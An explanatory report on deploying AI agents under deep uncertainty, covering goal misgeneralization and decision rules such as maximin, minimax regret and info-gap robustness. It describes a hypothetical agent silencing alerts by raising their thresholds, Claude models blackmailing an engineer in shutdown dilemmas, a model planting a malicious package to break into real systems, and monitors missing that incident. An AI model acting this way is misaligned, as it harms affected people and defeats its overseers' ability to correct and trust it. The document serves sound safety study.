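# Deciding whether to deploy an AI agent when its goals may not generalize and the coming shift has no known probabilities

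## Why a developer may have no probabilities to work with

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as giving answers. It might run code, send messages, pay out refunds or steer a character through a game. After training one, a developer has roughly three options: release it fully, release it with limits (to a few customers, say, or with a person approving certain actions), or hold it back. The large companies have written procedures for this decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, and company leaders accepted or rejected the recommendation. The company could not deploy a model above a "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently minimized the associated risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lets the assessment continue after deployment, using post-release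 monitoring as one input.

Procedures like these specify who decides and when. They don't establish how likely the agent is, once in use, to do something other than what its developer intended, and the decision seems to depend on that probability. The textbook way to choose is to list what might happen, assign each possibility a probability, and take the option with the best average result. For one kind of failure, nobody may be able to defend the probabilities, partly because training can leave an agent's goal only loosely determined.

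### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The developer writes a rule for assigning numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more reward. The agent learns behaviour that earned reward in training, and more than one goal may fit that behaviour.

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable spot. The agents still handled the levels well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. To find out what the agents were heading for,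 the researchers also tried a wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached this wall, it kept going right. Of the three possible descriptions of the behaviour, "go right" is therefore the most accurate, followed by "go to the wall" and then "get the coin".

Getting the coin was the intended goal, which is what the developer wants the agent to pursue. Going right was a proxy goal, a different goal that requires nearly the same behaviour in training but not everywhere. A level with the coin halfway along is a distinguishing situation because the two goals require different actions there. The failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one.

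"Goal" here describes behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure by three conditions in the new setting: the agent has the capabilities that the intended task requires, its behaviour does not fit that task, and its behaviour fits some other task. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or desire anything. The failure can occur even when the reward is correct, as it was in CoinRun, where the agent was rewarded if and only if it collected the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin example to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the training objective itself fails to capture what people want.

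An ordinary loss of competence looks quite different, and Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot around a 3D world. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. It scored far below the 0 or 1 that an agent would usually get by doing nothing or moving at random.

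This matters for release because the usual remedy for a clumsy agent can make a misdirected one worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world responds and a learned estimate of which results are good. Improving the world model makes the agent less clumsy, but if its estimate of good results is biased, the same improvement makes it better at planning toward the wrong results.

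Raw scores can also hide the problem. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. A character running right will often bump into a coin by accident, and the standard agent's lead of under four points may come only from dodging monsters and lava better.

### Three kinds of ignorance about the shift

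In CoinRun, the mix of levels changed between training and testing. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in training or testing and the mix in deployment. If the developers had foreseen the shift in CoinRun, they could have handled it with a small change to training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The problem is harder when a developer does not know what the shift will be, which can happen in several ways.

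Suppose an agent handles refund requests, and nearly every request in training came from an honest customer. The intended goal is to refund people who are owed money, but the goal of refunding whoever asks would have earned almost the same reward. A fraudulent request is a distinguishing situation because the two goals lead to different actions.

The developer may know every relevant type of request but not how common each will be after the shift. Fraud, for example, might make up one request in a thousand or one in twenty.

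A developer may also expect conditions to change without knowing how. Fraudsters might forge receipts, take over old accounts, or use some more sophisticated method. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and was then tested in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Training had never separated colour from shape, and a developer who did not know which would change would not have known to run that test.

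Finally, some situations are not on anyone's list of possibilities. An example is impossible, because naming a situation would add it to the list. The economist Frank Knight allowed for such situations in his 1921 book on risk, describing occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

Developers can learn more about the mix of requests from a longer test run if the testers draw requests from the population the agent will serve. Ten thousand such requests give a much more precise estimate of the share of fraud than a hundred do. If the testers draw from the old training mix, a longer run only gives a more precise estimate of the share of fraud in that mix, not the share the agent will face. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) make this point more generally in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine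 Learning*, where they explain that the standard check on held-out data supports conclusions only about a model's average performance on future data from the training distribution.

Longer testing helps much less in finding out what form the change will take. Someone has to think of a changed condition and build a stress test for it, with inputs designed to probe one behaviour. A long run may also turn up a situation nobody had listed, which developers can then add to the list. But a run without surprises provides little information about situations that arise only once the agent is in wide use.

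### Why past frequencies do not settle it

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can measure a risk when they know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with a die, or from records, as with fires in insured buildings. They face uncertainty when a situation is too close to unique for them to form such a group. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. Too few similar expansions exist to tabulate, so the manufacturer works from an estimate. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, with every gradation between the insurer and the manufacturer, and he insisted that business people in the manufacturer's position still judge probabilities, including how far to trust their own estimates.

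The developer of the refund agent would like to estimate probabilities from recorded cases, as the insurer does. The obvious sources are the records of earlier agents and this agent's own behaviour in tests, but neither is quite adequate.

One reason is that releasing the agent changes how people use it. Once customers notice that it pays out readily, more of them will make doubtful claims. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the simplified example of a bank that predicts who will default on a loan. Acting on the prediction, for instance by charging a higher interest rate, changes the chance of default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the effect as a map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ from the model's settings, $\theta$, to the distribution of situations that follows from deploying it. The developer needs $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{new}})$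 but has only data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})$ and cases the testers invented.

How people supervise an agent can also change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, although they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the very longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it. A failure rate measured in the early weeks, when people were approving most actions, would describe a way of working that many of them later gave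 up.

The agent's own actions can also cause the shift. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes of a small grid game with apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present during these episodes, so gathering shields made sense. Given 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed instead of focusing on apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters and did fine.

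The other reason is that training leaves behaviour in rare situations undetermined. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing situations in training. An agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing elsewhere, so its average training score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Real training only gets close to the best possible score, say within $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the proxy-following agent is an acceptable result of training. Now let $\beta$ be the share of distinguishing situations in deployment, and let $C$ be a loss that pursuing the proxy goal can exceed in each of them. The theorem guarantees that some agent that is acceptable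 in training falls short by more than $\beta C$ in deployment. With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $C = 0.8$, a training shortfall of at most 0.001 becomes a deployment shortfall of more than 0.4.

This result shows what can happen, but it doesn't give the odds that training will produce the bad agent. Those odds are hard to estimate from the record of earlier models. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random starting point. In every application they tried, from medical imaging to language processing, the models in a set did equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests. The behaviour need not be erratic, either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found largely coherent preferences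 in agents facing choices that the training objective had left open.

General-purpose systems can be used in so many ways that probabilities are even harder to estimate. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) note in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that once people know a model can write code, they can easily foresee someone tricking it into writing malware. It is much less clear how anyone would estimate the probability of this before large-scale release.

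This situation is now called deep uncertainty. RAND, the American research organisation that did much to develop the idea, says on its page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* that it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that describe how a system works, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Disagreement on any one of these is enough. A developer and an outside reviewer may agree on how bad a wrongly paid refund is and still be unable to settle on a model or the probabilities.

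### Expected value, maximin and regret on one table

A numerical example shows how the missing probabilities affect the choice. The table compares two options for the refund agent in two futures. A future is one complete setting of all the uncertain factors, and here only the amount of fraud varies. The payoffs are invented net benefits in arbitrary units. The table omits holding the agent back, which would earn 0 in both futures, because limited release does better in both.

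| Option | Payoff if fraud stays rare | Payoff if fraud becomes common | Worst payoff | Regret if rare | Regret if common | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Limited release | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Expected value weights each payoff by the probability of its future and adds up the results. If $p$ is the probability that fraud becomes common, full release is worth $10(1-p) - 3p = 10 - 13p$ and limited release is worth $4(1-p) + p = 4 - 3p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.6$. A developer who puts $p$ at 0.2 gets 7.4 against 3.4 and releases fully. A reviewer who puts it at 0.8 gets −0.4 against 1.6 and insists on limits. They agree on every payoff in the table, and the records available to them may not show which of them is nearer the truth. (Whether they should settle on some $p$ by judgement anyway is a long-running dispute.)

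Maximin does not use $p$. It selects the option with the highest worst-case payoff. Here that is limited release, whose worst payoff is 1, compared with −3 for full release. The 10 that full release would earn in the better future does not affect the choice.

An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that future. If fraud stays rare, the best payoff is 10, so limited release has a regret of 6. If fraud becomes common, the best payoff is 1, so full release, at −3, has a regret of 4. Minimax regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit to work by Savage in 1951, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is full release, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 6 for limited release. Maximin recommends limited release from the same table. The minimax regret choice depends on how much full release would lose if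 fraud became common. If it would lose 8 instead of 3, its largest regret would rise to 9, and minimax regret would also recommend limited release.

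## Setting out the options and what testing can show

In the refund example, the developer and the reviewer accepted the same payoffs from the start. In a real decision, much of the effort goes into agreeing on payoffs, because people who disagree about a release often have different concerns. One may expect riskier customers, while another may doubt that staff will catch the agent's mistakes.

Analysts often sort such a problem into a four-part table called XLRM. It comes from Robust Decision Making, a method that runs a model over many futures to find where a plan fails. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors the decision-maker does not control. L stands for levers, which are the options. R stands for relationships, the model that links options and uncertain factors to outcomes, and M stands for measures of success. The table fits RAND's definition of deep uncertainty quite well,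 because disputes about probabilities belong under X, disputes about how the system works under R, and disputes about what counts as a good outcome under M.

### An agent that maintains cloud systems

An agent might manage a company's cloud systems, the rented servers and databases that run its website and apps. When something looks wrong, monitoring software raises an alert and the agent deals with it. The intended goal is to keep the services working. In training, almost every successful task ended with a working service and a cleared alert, so the agent may have learned the proxy goal of clearing alerts.

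Usually an agent would take the same action under either goal. If a program has crashed, restarting it restores the service and clears the alert. The actions can differ in a distinguishing situation, such as an alert that a database is running out of space. An agent pursuing the intended goal would add storage. An agent pursuing the proxy goal could raise the threshold that triggers the alert, and the database would fill up a few days later with no further warning. Finding and changing the threshold takes some skill, so a more capable agent could do more damage here.

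| Part of XLRM | Entry for the cloud agent |
|---|---|
| X: uncertain factors | $f$, the share of distinguishing situations among tasks in deployment; $L$, the loss in each; $m$, the fraction of that loss which human review prevents |
| L: options | Full release; reviewed release, in which people approve consequential actions; no release |
| R: model | The formulas for the value of each option |
| M: measures of success | Average net benefit per task, compared with a requirement $r$ |

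(L means levers in the name XLRM and loss in the formulas.)

The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units per task. With no distinguishing situations, full release is worth 10. Review takes staff time and slows repairs, which reduces the value by 4, so reviewed release is worth 6. If the developer does not release the agent, the existing tools and engineers provide a value of 2. The developer's best single guesses, called the nominal estimates, are $f = 0.01$, $L = 100$ and $m = 0.8$.

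| Option | Value per task | Value at the nominal estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | $10 - fL$ | 9 |
| Reviewed release | $6 - fL(1-m)$ | 5.8 |
| No release | 2 | 2 |
| Sandbox study | $14f$ | 0.14 |

At these estimates, one task in a hundred is a distinguishing situation and loses 100, an average of 1 per task, so full release is worth 9. Review prevents 80% of that loss, so release with review is worth 6 − 0.2 = 5.8. In general, review lowers the value of each task by 4 and prevents an average loss of $fLm$, so it is better than full release only when $fLm$ is more than 4. At the nominal estimates $fLm$ is 0.8, and full release looks better by 3.2.

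The last row is an option the developer might add later, which is to keep the agent in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the systems) and study its failures. The value of the study starts at zero when there are no failures and rises with their number. Nobody would choose this option at the nominal estimates, but it is useful for checking whether adding an option changes how a decision rule ranks the others.

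Calling $f$ and $m$ exogenous is a simplification, because the developer could lower $f$ by choosing customers whose alerts are well designed, or raise $m$ by training the reviewers. Analysts usually list each such measure as another option with its own formula. Whatever remains uncertain after the developer picks an option stays under X.

### Who sets the requirement, and when

The requirement $r$ is the lowest average value per task that the decision-maker will accept. It depends on how much loss people will tolerate in return for the benefits, so no test can reveal it. The person accountable for the release should probably set it, after hearing from the customers whose services might fail and the engineers who would have to repair them. The team that built the agent knows it best but also has the most to gain from a low requirement. An outside reviewer who would lose nothing from a delay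 may prefer a high one, but can still check who chose the number, when, and why.

If $r$ is 2 or less, the developer can always meet it by not releasing the agent. If $r$ is above 6, reviewed release cannot meet it even if distinguishing situations never occur, so a manager who sets $r$ at 7 has ruled out review whatever the evidence about $f$.

This is why the decision-maker should fix $r$ before seeing the results. Suppose a stress case with $f = 0.055$ gives full release a value of 4.5 and reviewed release a value of 4.9. Someone who wants full release could then say that 4 is good enough, and someone who wants review could insist on 4.7, which only reviewed release meets. Both numbers sound reasonable, but each person would be choosing one to get the result they already wanted.

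Some flexibility in the requirement may be justified. In Robust Decision Making, analysis is a way for people to learn, and they may revise their objectives after seeing the trade-offs. Customers may not know how much reliability to demand until they see what they would have to give up for it. Decision-makers can record the original requirement and the reasons for it, then report the results under both the old and new values if they change it.

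*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal record. The decision-maker writes down how they framed the decision and why, and supports the claim that they understand it well enough with evidence that others can challenge. The researchers tried this on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Writing the record led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case, but had not yet tried them on anyone.

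The average can also look good when rare losses are disastrous. If one task in ten thousand causes a loss of 20,000, the average loss is only 2 per task and full release is still worth 8, but that one loss may put a customer out of business. A developer who cares about this needs a second requirement, such as a limit on the loss from any single task.

### Predicting goals from training history

People choose the requirement, but $f$, $L$ and $m$ are facts that the developer needs evidence about. The value of $f$ depends on which proxy goal the agent has learned. For example, an agent that learned to clear alerts will fail in different situations from one that learned to keep costs down. If the training history showed which goal the agent had learned, the developer would at least know which situations to count.

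Brown and Young studied this in small mazes. Each was an 8-by-8 grid containing an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 on every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. Twelve agents trained on one goal object for three million steps. Another 96 had a second stage of training, with three million more steps on a second goal object. Further agents trained with a worthless distractor object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

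The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. Pairing 24 objects in every possible way gave 276 evaluation environments, and each agent had 100 attempts at each. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never belonged to a training goal.

Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects it had never pursued, so the choices could have been haphazard. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score, $s$, for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

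$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model gives the agent a 73% chance of choosing A over B. If B's score is also 1 higher than C's, the chance of choosing A over C must be 88%. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Across the 108 agents trained without distractors, the predictions were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

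That figure measures how well some of a finished agent's choices predict its other choices, not how accurately its goals can be predicted from its training. It is still useful to a developer, because tests of some situations can provide evidence about others that resemble them. If the cloud agent silences alerts about disks and memory, for example, it may well do the same to alerts about the network.

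The agents' training history did affect their choices. They still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not include them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the new feature much less than they would have otherwise. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agent in the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues had followed colour over shape. A developer therefore can't assume that a rule from one experiment will predict which features another agent will favour.

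To predict these effects, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It simulates training with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. The value of an object depends on the numbers for its features. Simulated training adjusts those numbers until the goal object reaches a target value. If $\phi$ lists the goal's features, $w$ holds the ten numbers and $v^*$ is the target, then in the simplest case, where the network learns every feature equally easily and confuses none of them, one stage of training changes $w$ to

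$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{v^* - \phi \cdot w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi.$$

Training adds to each of the goal's features an equal share of the goal's shortfall from the target. Suppose the target is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 1 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it is already worth 1 because it is red, so training adds only 0.5 each to red and ring. The red ring is now worth 2, but the red cross is worth 2.5, because red has risen to 1.5 and cross is still at 1. In runs where the agent reached one of the two goals, it would choose the old one about 62% of the time. If the second goal had been a black ring, training would have raised ring to 1 instead of 0.5.

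Suppose an early stage of training rewarded the cloud agent for clearing alerts, and a later stage rewarded it for keeping services working, but on tasks where the alerts also cleared. As with the red ring, the later stage could strengthen the old goal, which the developer hoped to replace.

The full method also estimates how easily the network learns each feature and how often it confuses them, using 57 settings shared across all 298 agents. It predicted the agents' choices better than every simpler alternative the researchers tried. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training still worked on agents with two. A version that used only the last training stage did clearly worse. But a version that used both goals and ignored their order predicted almost as well as the full method, so order seems to explain a fairly small part of the variation.

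These results come from a toy setting, with one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random seed, and D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the seed can change a model's behaviour on stress tests. Brown and Young argue that their many similar training sequences partly make up for this. The harder problem is that they knew all the colours and shapes in advance, while a developer has no such list of features for cloud maintenance. "Clears alerts" may be only one of many goals that fit the training data.

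There is some evidence that early training matters in language models too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents discussed different specifications. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Methods like this may eventually help developers judge which proxy goals are likely, but they would still have to find out how often each one conflicts with the intended goal after release.

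### Whether alignment training carries over

A developer who finds a failure in testing will usually train the agent to avoid it, which lowers the failure rate in the test. This justifies a lower estimate of $f$ or $L$ only if the agent's behavior has also changed in situations that nobody tested.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude models behave in fictional dilemmas where an agent could do something unethical to achieve its goal. In one, the agent reads company emails, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and finds information it could use for blackmail. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Most of the training meant to make them behave well had consisted of conversations without tools, so acting as an agent was a distribution shift. The researchers think this gap in the training was largely responsible for the behavior.

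The researchers first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to only 15%. Examples that also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of these brought it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers point out that such training is therefore risky, because it removes the warning sign without removing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas.

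A less direct approach generalized better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice but never had to act itself. Training on just 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of this material worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of the near-copies, and the model also did better in the broader audit. Small details of the material made a large difference. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, the document setting out how it should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

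Two other methods helped. Training on fictional stories of well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also made the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improve faster, even though those conversations didn't require the tools.

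A good test score is weaker evidence of how the cloud agent will behave elsewhere when the tests closely resemble its training. Suppose the agent raises the threshold on disk alerts, and the developer responds by training it on many disk alerts. A perfect score on more disk alerts would then be little evidence of how the agent would handle an alert for an expiring security certificate. The developer would learn more from tests written by people who had not seen the training material. Even then, Kutasov and colleagues warn that a zero score on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere, and they ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models.

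Other researchers disagree somewhat about how often such fixes carry over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training to fix ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

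Both could be right. Chen and colleagues chose failures that people had already described well enough to build public benchmarks for, while Lindsey is summarising a team's experience with training meant to shape a model's behaviour in general. A developer worried about a proxy goal that nobody has identified is probably closer to Lindsey's situation, and should not count on training to fix what testing has missed.

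### When tests differ from deployment

Even a test that nobody has trained on can mislead if the agent behaves differently in it than in deployment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, gives a detailed example. Four Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environments and left them connected.

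In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. It put a malicious package on PyPI, a public online library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

Throughout the incident, the model mostly wrote that it was in a simulation, although the evidence indicated that the systems were real and the model was able to interpret it correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident in isolation, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

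The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When they added signs of a real system at one decision point, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its planned route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

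Every model in these incidents was trying to solve the exercise it had been given, and Anthropic describes the faults as biased reasoning and recklessness, so they are not clear cases of goal misgeneralization. They still matter to the release decision because Anthropic's checks before release did not lead it to expect misconduct this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in deployment is an open research problem.

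The incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on which cases people count. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests where the models might have reached the internet and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or roughly one in 23,500. But when the company rebuilt a version of the exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate across all transcripts seems to be low more because the dangerous conditions seldom arose than because this model behaved well in them. A new group of customers could make those conditions much more common, so $f$ in the cloud example could rise sharply without any change in the agent.

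A short test could also make the cloud agent look more obedient than it would be at the end of a long repair, because the instructions would still be fresh. The original runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. When the researchers inserted, immediately before a harmful action, a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

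Models may also recognise tests and behave differently as a result. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic publishes work on how models work internally, found that a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences could detect its awareness of an evaluation even when the model had not mentioned it. But the tool can produce false statements, so a developer cannot rely on it to discard every test that the agent has recognised.

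When an agent recognizes a test, it is hard to know whether the results will understate or overstate its failures. It may behave better than usual because it thinks people are watching, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. In simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but always after writing that their environment was simulated. Since they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about using this result to predict their behaviour in the real world.

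Human review has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. This suggests that $m$ depends heavily on what the reviewers look at. A reviewer who only reads the cloud agent's report that it has resolved an alert may approve a change they would have rejected after checking the database. Reading the agent's reasoning may also become less useful over time. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

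### Inputs that a developer can defend

This evidence can support a nominal estimate of each of $f$, $L$ and $m$, with a range around it, and an account of what the model leaves out. It doesn't give the developer a probability for each value these quantities could take.

The nominal estimates can come from ordinary work. Engineers can estimate $f$ for a proxy goal they have already thought of without running the agent, by reading 2,000 past alerts and counting those that someone could have cleared without fixing the fault. If they find 20, then $f = 0.01$. Records of past outages can provide a figure for $L$, though a few very expensive outages may dominate the average. For $m$, the developer can plant harmful actions among those awaiting approval and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 40 out of 50, a first estimate is 0.8. But $m$ is a share of the loss, not of the actions,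 so if the 10 actions they missed would have caused half the damage, $m$ is only 0.5.

Setting ranges takes more judgement. Finding 20 cases among 2,000 gives a conventional 95% confidence interval for $f$ of roughly 0.006 to 0.015. This interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that future alerts will resemble past ones and that the engineers have identified the right proxy goal, and these are the two assumptions most in doubt. At a customer with badly designed monitoring, the agent might be able to silence alerts without a repair in half of all tasks. A developer who cannot rule out such customers might consider values of $f$ from 0 to 0.5. The developer might also vary the other inputs, $L$ from 50 to 200 and $m$ from 0.5 to 0.9, with reasons for each limit. A narrower range is fine if the developer can explain what rules out the other values, such as a contract that restricts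 the agent to customers whose systems the engineers have inspected.

Such a range does not imply that values near the middle are more likely than values near the ends. It also should not depend on whether the agent passes. If the developer narrows the range after seeing that full release fails near the top, the analysis has the same defect as one whose requirement was chosen after the results were known.

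The account of what the model leaves out should explain why each simplification is close enough to the truth for this decision. Barrett and colleagues ask for this, and also for a statement of what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters. For the cloud agent, the account would include at least the following:

- The formulas assume that the agent follows the proxy goal in every distinguishing situation. If it did so in only half of them, the expected loss would halve. Brown and Young's agents often had mixed preferences, so this is a real possibility, but the developer would need evidence from the finished agent before relying on it.
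- The uncertain factors may get worse together. During a major outage, unusual alerts could become more common, each mistake could cost more, and tired reviewers could miss more of them. Starting from the nominal estimates, raising $f$ to 0.05 lowers the value of reviewed release by 0.8, raising $L$ to 200 lowers it by 0.2, and reducing $m$ to 0.5 lowers it by 0.3. All three changes at once lower it by 4.8, from 5.8 to 1, because the formula multiplies them.
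- Each formula describes a single period, but customers may bring the agent different work once they trust it, and reviewers may start approving actions out of habit.
- Ordinary mistakes and attacks by outsiders do not appear separately. The starting values of 10 and 6 are supposed to allow for them already, and a change in conditions could make those values wrong too.
- The agent may have learned a proxy goal that nobody has considered. The engineers' count of past alerts would then miss the situations in which it fails, and even a wide range for $f$ would be a guess about the effects of a goal they cannot name.

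## Info-gap: how wrong can the estimate be before the agent fails

The developer of the cloud agent has a nominal estimate of $f$, the share of distinguishing situations in deployment, and good reasons to distrust it. Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory as a method for choosing between options without putting a probability on the error. The name refers to the gap between what people know and what they need to know to make a responsible decision. Ben-Haim (2016) writes in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* that people whose models are basically correct don't need the theory. It is for people who must decide now although they will know much more next year, or whose subject is changing in ways they understand poorly.

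The usual approach is to pick the option that does best if the estimate is correct. An info-gap analyst instead works out how wrong the estimate could be before each option became unacceptable, and prefers the option that can tolerate the larger error.

### From an estimate to a measure of robustness

In *Innovations and Info-Gaps*, Ben-Haim and Cogan build an info-gap analysis from a model of the system, a performance requirement and a model of the uncertainty. The release decision already has the first two. With $L$ fixed at 100 and $m$ at 0.8, full release is worth $10 - 100f$ per task and reviewed release is worth $6 - 20f$. Suppose the manager sets the requirement $r$ at 3, which is 1 more than the company gets by not releasing the agent.

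The model of uncertainty is a family of sets, one for each horizon of uncertainty $h$. If the developer measures error as a plain difference from the nominal estimate of 0.01, the sets are

$$U(h) = \{\, f : |f - 0.01| \le h,\ 0 \le f \le 1 \,\}, \qquad h \ge 0.$$

$U(0)$ contains only the estimate, 0.01. $U(0.02)$ contains every value from 0 to 0.03, and $U(0.05)$ every value from 0 to 0.06. Each set contains all the smaller ones. The developer doesn't have to say which $h$ is right, or that values near 0.01 are more likely than values further away.

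The info-gap robustness of an option is the largest $h$ at which every member of $U(h)$ meets the requirement. If $V(f)$ is the option's value,

$$\hat{h}(r) = \max\Big\{\, h : \min_{f \in U(h)} V(f) \ge r \Big\}.$$

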